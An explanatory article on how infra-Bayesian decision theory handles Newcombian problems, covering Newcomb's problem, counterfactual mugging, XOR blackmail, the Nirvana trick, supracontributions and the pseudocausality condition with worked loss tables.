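# Newcombian problems in infra-Bayesianism: environments that depend on an agent's policy

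## What is a Newcombian problem, and why did infra-Bayesianism set out to handle it?

A Newcombian problem is a decision problem in which what happens depends on the agent's whole policy, the complete rule that fixes what it would do after anything it might observe. Even parts of the rule that the agent never uses can affect what happens. The term belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020 for agents whose world is too complicated to model in full. Instead of describing each possible world by a single probability distribution, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and judges each policy by how it would do under the worst of them.

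### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Newcombian problems are named after Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Before the game starts, a predictor called Omega predicts the agent's choice and puts the $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicts one-boxing. In the standard version, Omega is never wrong.

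Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses by what its act will cause. When it chooses, the million is already either there or not, and also taking the clear box adds $1,000 in both cases, so a CDT agent two-boxes and leaves with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that is evidence for the best outcome. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so an EDT agent one-boxes. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent ranks whole policies by how well they do, judged from the outset. The one-boxing policy earns $1 million and the two-boxing policy earns $1,000, so a UDT agent also one-boxes.

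CDT may not always recommend two-boxing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the possibility that an agent facing the boxes is a simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the real box. An agent that gives this some probability may have a causal reason to one-box, because one-boxing in the simulation would cause the predictor to put the money in the real box.

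EDT and UDT agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP in March 2021. Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so both CDT and EDT refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950 (half of $1 million less half of $100), compared with zero for a policy of refusing, so UDT pays. According to Kosoy, a CDT or EDT agent would bind itself to pay if someone offered it the means before the toss, but it has no mechanism of its own for doing so.

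### The definition

The agent takes actions from a set A and receives observations from a set O. A history is the record of its actions and observations so far. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores a complete outcome, where 0 is best. In Newcomb's problem, the two actions are one-boxing and two-boxing, and the observation is how much money the agent ends up with.

Brittany Gelb defines a Newcombian problem in the fifth part of the sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). It differs from an ordinary environment, the kind that reinforcement learning theory studies, in what it takes as input:

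| | Ordinary environment | Newcombian problem with horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Input | past actions and observations, plus the current action | the agent's policy, plus a string of fewer than H observations |
| Output | a probability distribution over the next observation | a probability distribution over the next observation |
| In symbols | μ : (A × O)\* × A → ΔO | ν : Π_H × O^(<H) → ΔO |

Here ΔO is the set of probability distributions over O, and the horizon H is the number of action-observation steps in the problem. Π_H is the set of policies, each of which assigns an action to every string of fewer than H observations. The right-hand side doesn't list past actions because the policies are deterministic, so the policy and the observations determine them. A Newcombian problem also includes a loss function L, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sequence of H action-observation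 pairs.

Once the agent has a policy π, the policy supplies every action and ν supplies the probability of every observation. Together they determine a distribution over complete outcomes, written ν^π. The optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss under its own distribution:

π\* ∈ argmin over π of E_(ν^π)[L]

When the agent considers a different policy, the distribution changes with it. This is UDT's rule, stated in terms of losses.

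Newcomb's problem has horizon 1. The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so the only observation string is the empty one and there are just two policies:

- π₁ one-boxes. ν(π₁, empty) gives $1,000,000 with probability 1, and the loss is 0.
- π₂ two-boxes. ν(π₂, empty) gives $1,000 with probability 1, and the loss is 1.

So π₁ is optimal. Taking both boxes when the opaque one is full would pay more, $1,001,000, but this outcome has probability zero under every policy the agent could have. Only π₂ takes both boxes, and ν(π₂, empty) leaves the opaque box empty. CDT's argument for two-boxing still depends on this outcome, since "$1,000 more in both cases" compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 when the opaque box is full.

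Newcomb's problem is too simple to show why the wider definition is necessary. The agent makes a single choice and observes nothing beforehand, so knowing its action is the same as knowing its policy. An ordinary environment in which one-boxing yields $1 million and two-boxing yields $1,000 therefore produces exactly the same distributions as Newcomb's problem.

Counterfactual mugging cannot be treated this way. Suppose the coin lands tails for two agents, one that would have paid after heads and one that would have refused. They have the same history and no choice to make that could distinguish them, so an ordinary environment must give both the same distribution over what comes next. But Omega gives the first agent $1 million and the second nothing, which is possible only if the outcome depends on the policy itself. Any ordinary environment, however, can be turned into a Newcombian problem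 by running it for H steps with a loss attached and letting the policy choose the actions.

### Where the term comes from

The idea is a few years older than its present name. In 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy, used the terms "policy-dependent environment" and "UDT/policy-selection problem". A later post in the same sequence, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, used "policy selection problems". By March 2021 Kosoy was using the adjective, and spoke on AXRP of "those Newcombian scenarios" without defining them. Gelb's sequence later gave a formal definition of "Newcombian problem", crediting a video lecture by Kosoy on how to formalise such problems. The 2020 introduction now carries a note that its notation is obsolete and that newcomers should read Gelb. Many decision theorists use "Newcomb-like" for roughly the same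 family of puzzles. The Newcomblike decision processes of reinforcement learning research are a separate formalism.

### An agent smaller than its world

Kosoy came to these puzzles from learning theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) restates a research programme that she first described in 2018. One of its aims is to prove mathematical statements about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it does not know. Commenting in about 2019 on the forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Kosoy complained that philosophers, and researchers in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separate the question of how to decide given a model of the world from the question of how to learn that model, and then ignore the learning. In Newcomb's problem, they give the agent a causal diagram that already includes Omega, whereas a real agent would have to learn that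 Omega exists and what it does.

In Bayesian learning theory, an agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that each describe one way the environment might be. The setting is realizable if the prior gives the true environment positive probability, and non-realizable if it gives it probability zero. For the realizable case, Gelb's opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that, as long as the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions eventually match what happens under that policy. This guarantee doesn't apply in the non-realizable case.

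The post uses coin flips to show that this matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose an agent believes that it is watching independent flips of a coin with some fixed bias, and considers all biases equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is tolerable even though the agent is wrong about the mechanism. Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After those fifteen flips the agent has seen five heads and estimates the probability of another at 6/17, or about 0.35, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. Its estimate is then 2/3, but the next thirty-two flips are all tails. The estimate keeps swinging back and forth, however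 much data the agent sees.

Kosoy holds that an agent in the real world is always in the non-realizable setting, because it is smaller than the world. It has to do computations with every hypothesis in its prior, so each hypothesis must be simpler than the agent, and a world that contains the agent is not. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity, and it applies to predictors too. If Omega can model an agent called Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly in return, because his model of Omega would contain a perfect model of himself. Kosoy gave a more direct paradox on AXRP, which is that an agent that learned a prediction of its own action could do the opposite. When the host, Daniel Filan, described non-realizability and predictors as separate aims of the theory, Kosoy corrected him and called predictors a special case of non-realizability.

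One reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is such an obstacle to learning. The reader's example was a function on graphs that returns either the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to each other) or the size of the largest independent set (a group with no two points joined). Both are intractable to compute in general. Yet a learner that can ask questions can tell the two hypotheses apart by submitting a single graph of n points in which every pair is joined, since the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Someone replied that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about worlds with predictors, because identifying the correct hypothesis is of limited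 use to an agent that cannot compute what the hypothesis implies for its next decision.

### From single hypotheses to sets

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify one property of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, including those the agent cannot predict. Averaging many such hypotheses does not help, because the average is still a single distribution with definite predictions about everything. Kosoy calls this "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is certain to be zero, with no restriction on the other bits. The agent still has a prior, but over such sets, and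 if the true world lies in one of them, the agent can learn that and exploit it.

The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a set. It considers the worst case, as though an adversary, whom Appel and Kosoy call Murphy, had picked the member. Gelb's post uses an example to show how this helps against a predictor called Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Omega picks one to ask, and the agent may bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the agent's bets.

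Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. Whatever single distribution he adopts, either "yes" or "no" has at least an even chance of being right, so he always expects one of the bets to earn at least five cents, and he bets. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask one that he would get wrong, so his real expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. He could avoid this by supposing that his bets alter the facts, but that would be an odd belief about causes. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, takes as her hypothesis the whole set of distributions from which Bob chose one. This hypothesis contains no model of how Omega thinks or of Ingrid herself. However she plans to bet, the set contains a distribution in which Omega picks the question to her disadvantage, so the worst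 case of betting is a loss. Declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

Winning the million in Newcomb's problem is harder than declining a bad bet, and a set of environments is not enough by itself to do it. The 2020 introduction lists three requirements for choosing policies by their worst case. First, the agent needs a way to update on evidence without overturning its earlier plan. Simple updating overturns that plan in counterfactual mugging. Second, hypotheses that behave alike in every relevant way should count as one. Third, the framework should accommodate "any UDT problem where the environment cares about what you would do".

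This last item is on the list because the environments in the sets are ordinary ones, which respond to the agent's actions but don't depend on its policy. Diffractor and Vanessa saw a way around this. Murphy sees the policy before choosing an environment, so the choice can depend on the policy even though no single environment does.

Preparing for the worst environment in a set is not enough to solve Newcomb's problem. Suppose the set holds two environments, one with a full opaque box and one with an empty box. Murphy picks the empty box whatever the agent's policy is. The agent is then guaranteed $1,000 if it two-boxes and nothing if it one-boxes, so it two-boxes, just as a CDT agent would. Murphy needs a reason to fill the box for a one-boxer. Appel and Kosoy's "Nirvana trick" provides one by giving the agent an enormous imaginary reward whenever its action proves a prediction false.

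## How does an infra-Bayesian agent choose when its policy is predicted?

An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by the worst environment that its hypothesis allows. Write E for the set of environments in the hypothesis, and V(π, e) for the reward the agent can expect if it follows policy π in environment e. The agent chooses

π\* ∈ argmax over π of [ min over e in E of V(π, e) ]

The inner minimum is Murphy's reply to each policy.

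An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and averages across hypotheses with an ordinary prior. This mostly keeps it from being paralysed by the possibility of disasters such as a meteor strike. Suppose it gives 95% to a hypothesis in which a gambling game works normally, and 5% to one in which anything can happen, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does. That hypothesis therefore contributes the same amount to every policy's value, and the agent plays the game as if the first hypothesis were certain. The protection is weaker if the agent's actions can still change the worst case under the second hypothesis. If the agent's only hypothesis allowed for a meteor strike, it would plan for one.

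### The Nirvana trick

In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa gave a method for turning a Newcombian problem into a set of ordinary environments. The set has one environment for each policy that Omega might predict, with that prediction hard-coded. Each environment behaves as the original problem would if the agent had the predicted policy, whatever the agent's actual policy is. If the agent ever deviates from the predicted policy, it goes to "Nirvana" and collects the enormous reward, so Murphy picks an environment in which the prediction is correct.

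In Newcomb's problem there are two possible predictions, and therefore two environments:

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts one-boxing | Omega predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

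With Nirvana, the agent one-boxes instead of two-boxing. It never receives the infinite reward, because Murphy can always avoid it by predicting correctly. Appel and Kosoy require hypotheses to give Murphy some way to keep the agent out of Nirvana, whatever the agent's policy. Otherwise the agent would ignore everything else and pursue a reward it never receives.

An agent would also one-box if the trick were reversed, so that it assumed the best case and expected infinite punishment for contradicting a prediction. Kosoy accepts this but prefers assuming the worst case because it provides a guarantee that assuming the best case does not. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn those hypotheses, then in the long run it gets at least the reward that the matching hypothesis guarantees.

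### Infinite reward, or a reward of 1 forever

Diffractor and Vanessa described two ways to set the reward for Nirvana. It can be infinite, or it can be 1, the highest reward for a single step, at every step from then on.

Infinite reward deters Murphy even when the agent has only a tiny chance of contradicting the prediction, because any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. With some further machinery, this version covers every problem in which changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. For example, it covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one in which Omega requires one-boxing forever. Appel and Kosoy proved that when the hypothesis consists of a single problem of this kind, the agent makes the same choices as UDT.

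Because Nirvana gives infinite reward, the agent's policy can't be random. An agent that tossed a coin between two actions would contradict any hard-coded action half the time, and so would expect infinite reward whatever Murphy did. An agent that needs randomness has to get it from a device in the environment, such as a random number generator, which may be biased or which Omega may be able to inspect. Infinite reward also complicates the prior, because averaging several hypotheses requires removing Nirvana from each, taking the average and then putting Nirvana back.

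Defining Nirvana as a reward of 1 forever is neater and closer to ordinary learning theory, but it covers fewer problems, because Murphy can sometimes lower the agent's expected value by predicting falsely, even after Nirvana is counted. Suppose that a false prediction lowers the agent's expected value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the agent gets a chance to contradict it with probability 0.01. Nirvana then adds at most 0.01, so Murphy predicts falsely. Murphy can also do so if the contradiction would come so late that the agent's discounting makes the reward from Nirvana small.

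The trick in both versions follows from how an agent evaluates a policy, although it looks like something added to get the right answer. According to a later comment under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, it began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now "pops straight out" of the mathematics. The agent discards every outcome that contradicts the policy and takes the worst of what remains. If nothing remains, Murphy has nothing to choose from, and the minimum of an empty set is infinite by convention. If rewards can't exceed 1, the corresponding value is 1. A contradiction therefore already has the highest possible value, so it needs no special reward.

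### Deleting probability

Gelb's 2025 version of the theory starts from this idea and doesn't use Nirvana. It works with losses between 0 and 1, so Murphy now maximizes the expected loss. When the agent contradicts a prediction, the probability of that course of events disappears.

To allow for this, the theory replaces probability distributions with contributions. A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is the usual sum,

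E_θ[L] = Σ θ(x) L(x)

and nobody scales the remaining probabilities back up to 1. If an outcome with loss 0.8 has probability 0.5 and the other half is missing, the expected loss is 0.4.

Missing probability therefore counts as an outcome with zero loss, the best there is. Treating reward as 1 minus loss makes the link to Nirvana explicit:

1 − Σ θ(x) L(x) = Σ θ(x) (1 − L(x)) + (1 − Σ θ(x))

The last term is the missing probability multiplied by a reward of 1. Deleting probability therefore has the same effect as sending the agent to a Nirvana where it receives a reward of 1 forever.

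The agent's uncertainty takes the form of a supracontribution, which is a set Θ of contributions with four properties:

- It contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome probability 0.
- It is closed, so it contains the limit of any sequence of its members that has one.
- It is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.
- It is downward closed, so if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

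The expected loss under Θ is the largest expected loss of any member. Including the smaller contributions doesn't change this maximum, because removing probability cannot increase the expected loss. A supracontribution is like a set of distributions with degrees of membership. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest number by which one can multiply it and still get a member of Θ.

The smallest supracontribution, written ⊥, contains only the zero contribution. Its expected loss is 0 for every loss function, so Murphy never gains by steering the agent into it.

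### Building the decision process

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its world. Each action moves the world from one hidden state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent sees only an observation. In a supra-POMDP, each state and action lead to a supracontribution over next states, from which Murphy picks a member.

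Gelb's construction turns any Newcombian problem ν into a supra-POMDP. Each state stores a predicted policy and the observations so far, and the agent sees only the latest observation. At the start Murphy may choose any predicted policy. After that, the process follows three rules:

- If the agent's action matches the predicted policy, the prediction stays the same and ν gives the probabilities of the next observation.
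- If the action doesn't match, the next step is ⊥, which deletes all the probability on that path.
- When the episode ends, the process starts again, and Murphy may choose a new prediction for the next episode.

For a single episode, this gives a simple way to calculate the worst-case loss of a policy π. For each policy π′ that Murphy could predict, we write down the probability of each outcome as if the agent had policy π′. We then delete the outcomes that include an action π would not take, multiply each remaining probability by its loss, and add up the results. The worst-case loss of π is the largest total over all choices of π′. Murphy may also mix predictions at random, but the loss from a mixture is an average of the losses from its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An agent following infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case loss.

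In Newcomb's problem, let winning $1 million have loss 0 and winning $1,000 have loss 1. Against a one-boxer, a true prediction gives a loss of 0, and a false prediction deletes everything, which also gives 0, so the worst case is 0. Against a two-boxer, a true prediction gives a loss of 1 and a false one gives 0, so the worst case is 1. The agent minimizes its worst-case loss, so it one-boxes. Murphy is indifferent between a true and a false prediction against a one-boxer, whereas it would prefer a true one if Nirvana were infinite, but the agent's decision is the same in both cases.

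### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000, which states that exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this statement is true. ("XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other but not both".)

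An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites. Refusing is the better policy here, because an agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time, and loses $1,000 each time. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites. Both agents have the same 1% chance of losing $1 million.

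On Gelb's scale, losing nothing has loss 0, losing $1,000 has loss 0.001 and losing $1 million has loss 1. Murphy's options are:

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts paying | Murphy predicts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent pays but Murphy predicts that it will refuse. The letter then arrives only when there are termites, which has probability 0.01. Paying contradicts the prediction, and this deletes the one outcome in which the agent would have lost $1 million. Murphy therefore does better by correctly predicting that the agent will pay. If the agent refuses, Murphy can't raise the expected loss above 0.01 with either prediction. IBDT therefore refuses the blackmail. Paying would increase the expected loss by 0.00099, which is the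 $990 that a payer can expect to hand over.

### Counterfactual mugging

Gelb's version of counterfactual mugging keeps the $100 payment after heads but lowers the prize to $10,000, from the $1 million that Kosoy used on AXRP. CDT and EDT still refuse to pay. Winning $10,000 has loss 0, losing $100 has loss 1, and breaking even has loss 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts paying | Murphy predicts refusing | Worst case |
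|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

An IBDT agent pays. Murphy could falsely predict that the agent will refuse, which would deny it the $10,000 after tails. But after heads the agent would pay anyway, which would contradict the prediction and delete that half of the probability. The agent's loss would then be 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 it loses under a correct prediction, so Murphy predicts correctly.

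IBDT and EDT agents also make opposite choices in this problem. On Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the Nirvana trick looks like a roundabout form of EDT in which the agent gives zero probability to Omega being wrong.

In all three problems, Murphy can never increase the agent's loss by making the prediction false, so the agent's worst case is also what would actually happen. This is not true in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

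### Why the agent still pays after seeing heads

The table for counterfactual mugging shows that paying is the best plan before the toss, but it doesn't yet show that the agent will pay once the coin has landed heads. If the agent discarded the tails branch and scaled up what was left, Murphy could impose a loss of 1 on a payer by predicting payment, but only 0.990 on a refuser by predicting refusal, so the agent would refuse.

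Diffractor and Vanessa used a simpler game to show what goes wrong. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". Its hypothesis contains two environments:

- In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent should say "tails" after tails, since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose that it plans to do this and the coin lands heads. If it looks only at the heads branch, its two options seem equally good, because each gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But the plan for tails contributes 0.5 in COPY (half of 1) and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS (half of 0.5). When the agent adds these amounts to half of the reward from the heads branch, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY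 and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails".

The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps the value of the branch that did not happen. In the 2020 version, each member of a hypothesis is a pair (m, b), where m assigns weights to outcomes and b is a fixed amount of expected reward. The weights need not add up to 1. When the agent makes an observation, it removes from m the outcomes that the observation rules out and adds to b the reward it would have expected from them. It then rescales all the pairs together, because rescaling each one separately, as Bayesian updating does with distributions, would erase the differences that the worst case depends on.

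In counterfactual mugging, the tails branch contributes a loss of 0 if Omega predicted payment and 0.495 if Omega predicted refusal. An agent that has seen heads adds these to the losses on the heads branch and gets the same four totals as before the toss. The worst-case loss is still 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays.

Appel and Kosoy proved that this holds in general, as Theorem 5 of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*. If an agent prefers one continuation to another after updating on some history, then at the outset it would also have preferred the whole policy containing that continuation. The same is true of indifference. This property, called dynamic consistency, means that the agent never has a reason to bind its future self, unlike an agent that follows CDT or EDT.

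The update requires more knowledge than Bayes' rule, because the agent can't calculate b without knowing its utility function and what it would have done on every branch that did not happen. Appel and Kosoy treat this as a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet. One reader questioned whether the standard is worth meeting, since humans are not dynamically consistent and a theory meant to model them might need something weaker. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already satisfies, but expected that practical learning algorithms might use a simplified update.

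## Which Newcombian problems does the method get wrong?

On AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, then narrowed the claim to "a very large class" of them. The main exception is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Here Murphy can make a false prediction that keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the prediction false.

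### Transparent boxes

In this version the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. Omega is never wrong, and it fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The agent needs a plan for a full box and another for an empty one, so there are four policies. The loss is 0 for winning $1 million, 0.999 for winning $1,000 and 1 for winning nothing.

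| Agent's policy | What really happens | True loss | Murphy's most harmful prediction | Worst-case loss under IBDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Box is full, agent wins $1 million | 0 | One-box only if empty | 1 |
| One-box only if full | Box is full, agent wins $1 million | 0 | Always two-box | 0.999 |
| One-box only if empty | Box is empty, agent wins nothing | 1 | One-box only if empty (true) | 1 |
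| Always two-box | Box is empty, agent wins $1,000 | 0.999 | Always two-box (true) | 0.999 |

If an agent always one-boxes, Murphy can falsely predict that it will one-box when the box is empty but two-box when it is full. Omega then leaves the box empty because of the predicted two-boxing. The agent sees the empty box, one-boxes as predicted, and wins nothing. Because the agent never sees a full box, its actions never contradict the prediction, so no probability disappears and Murphy is not penalized for the false prediction.

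IBDT evaluates every policy as if the box will be empty, so it ranks "always one-box" tied for last, even though that policy would win $1 million. It also ties "one-box only if full", which wins $1 million, with "always two-box", which wins $1,000. An agent that chose the better of these two would do so only by luck.

Making Nirvana infinitely rewarding doesn't break the tie, because the agent has no chance of reaching it. Repeating the game doesn't help either, since Murphy can make the same false prediction in every episode without penalty.

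### When the empty box matters instead

A small change to Omega's rule removes the difficulty. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. Omega has to fill the box for an agent with this policy, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

IBDT finds this policy. To hurt the agent, Murphy would have to leave the box empty, which requires a prediction that the agent will two-box on seeing it empty. But the agent would take only the empty box, contradicting the prediction. On a scale where $1,001,000 has loss 0 and $1,000 has loss 1, the worst-case losses of all four policies equal their true losses: 0 for the best policy, about 0.001 for "always one-box", and 1 for the two policies that two-box on an empty box.

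Appel and Kosoy described the difference between the two versions in 2020. In the empty-box version, the agent is willing to make a bad situation slightly worse so that it won't arise. If Murphy brings it about anyway, the agent gets to act and refute the prediction. In the full-box version, the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse, by giving up $1,000, so that it can arise, but Murphy can still withhold it.

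### Pseudocausality

Gelb's sequence gives an exact condition, called pseudocausality, that separates these cases. For a policy π\*, let C_π\* be the set of complete outcomes in which every action is one that π\* would take, whatever the observations are. A Newcombian problem ν satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

if every outcome that has positive probability under ν^π lies in C_π\*, then π is also optimal.

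In other words, suppose Murphy treats an agent with policy π\* as though it had policy π. If the agent would never do anything to reveal the mistake, then the mistake must not make the agent worse off.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail this test:

- For "always one-box", compare "one-box only if empty". The only outcome of that policy is that the agent sees an empty box, takes it and wins nothing. An agent that always one-boxes would act in the same way on seeing an empty box, but the loss is 1 instead of 0.
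- For "one-box only if full", compare "always two-box". Its only outcome is that the agent sees an empty box, takes both and wins $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would do this too, but the loss is 0.999 instead of 0.

The method gets counterfactual mugging right. The optimal policy is to pay, so an agent that refuses departs from it whenever the coin lands heads, which happens half the time. The method also gets the original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the empty-box version right, for similar reasons.

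In the 2020 theory, the same word meant a stricter condition, which ignores losses and rules out every undetectable misprediction, including those that would help the agent. The empty-box version fails this condition. If the agent's policy is to one-box only if the box is full, Murphy could predict "always one-box" and fill the box, and the agent's behavior would never reveal the mistake. But Murphy has no reason to do this, because the agent would get $1 million instead of $1,000. On AXRP, Kosoy called such problems "effectively" pseudocausal, because events of probability zero can influence the agent's fortunes in only one direction.

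### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose an agent faces the same Newcombian problem in episode after episode. Its total loss is a weighted average of its losses L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on:

L_γ = (1 − γ)(L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and later episodes count for more as it approaches 1. Write M_ν for the supra-POMDP built from the problem ν, in which Murphy chooses a prediction for each episode. A theorem in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has two parts, both of which assume that ν satisfies pseudocausality:

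- As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve in M_ν approaches the lowest true loss in ν.
- If a family of policies, one for each γ, becomes optimal for M_ν in this limit, then it also becomes optimal for ν.

The proof starts from the fact that Murphy can always predict truthfully. A policy's worst-case loss is therefore never below its true loss, so no policy has a worst-case loss below L\*, the optimal true loss for one episode.

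We still have to show that the agent can get close to L\*. Suppose it follows π\* in every episode. By pseudocausality, if a prediction raises the agent's loss above L\*, π\* has some chance of contradicting it, so the prediction deletes some probability. Murphy has only finitely many strategies that matter within an episode, so the share of probability that survives a harmful strategy has a maximum α < 1. After m harmful episodes, at most α^m of the probability is left.

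This puts two limits on Murphy. The total loss can't exceed α^m, because no loss is greater than 1. It also can't exceed what the agent would suffer if it lost 1 in each of the first m episodes, where losses weigh most, and L\* in all the others:

1 − γ^m + L\*γ^m

If m is large, almost no probability is left to contribute to the expected loss. If m is small, the harmful episodes barely affect the average once γ is close to 1. So the worst-case loss can't stay above L\* in the limit, whatever m Murphy chooses.

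The second part follows because a policy's true loss is never above its worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss approaches L\*, the true loss must also approach L\*.

Pseudocausality is also necessary for the losses to converge. Without it, every optimal policy has some harmful misprediction that the policy would never contradict. Murphy can make that misprediction in every episode without deleting anything. If the agent follows a suboptimal policy instead, Murphy can predict it correctly. In both cases, the agent's loss in every episode exceeds L\* by at least some fixed amount.

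### A predictor that sometimes errs

The full-box version becomes pseudocausal if Omega makes mistakes. Suppose that when an agent would two-box on seeing a full box, Omega wrongly fills the box with probability e. Winning $1,001,000 is now possible, so we assign it a loss of 0 and assign winning nothing a loss of 1. Winning $1 million then has loss a ≈ 0.001, and winning $1,000 has loss b ≈ 0.999.

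Suppose the agent one-boxes only if the box is full, and Murphy predicts that it will always two-box. With probability 1 − e the box is empty, and the agent two-boxes as predicted. With probability e the box is full, and the agent contradicts the prediction by one-boxing. In a single episode, this chance of contradiction is too weak to deter Murphy from making the prediction. The worst-case loss is (1 − e)b, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes, so IBDT is still indifferent between the two policies.

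Over many episodes the deletions add up. If Murphy predicts falsely in m episodes out of n, the agent's average loss is

(1 − e)^m [a + (b − a)m/n]

The bracket is the average loss if the agent never gets to contradict Murphy, and the factor in front is the probability that it never does. Murphy picks the m that makes the product largest. Gelb works out what happens when Murphy always predicts falsely and when Murphy mostly predicts truthfully. Maximizing over every m, with the same definitions and e = 0.01, gives:

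| Episodes | Worst-case loss, one-box only if full | Worst-case loss, always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

Making more than about 100 false predictions doesn't help Murphy, however long the game lasts, because each one deletes 1% of what remains. A hundred false predictions would fill the whole game at n = 100 but only 1% of it at n = 10,000. From about 99,000 episodes on, Murphy does best by making no false predictions, and the worst-case loss equals the true loss of about 0.001.

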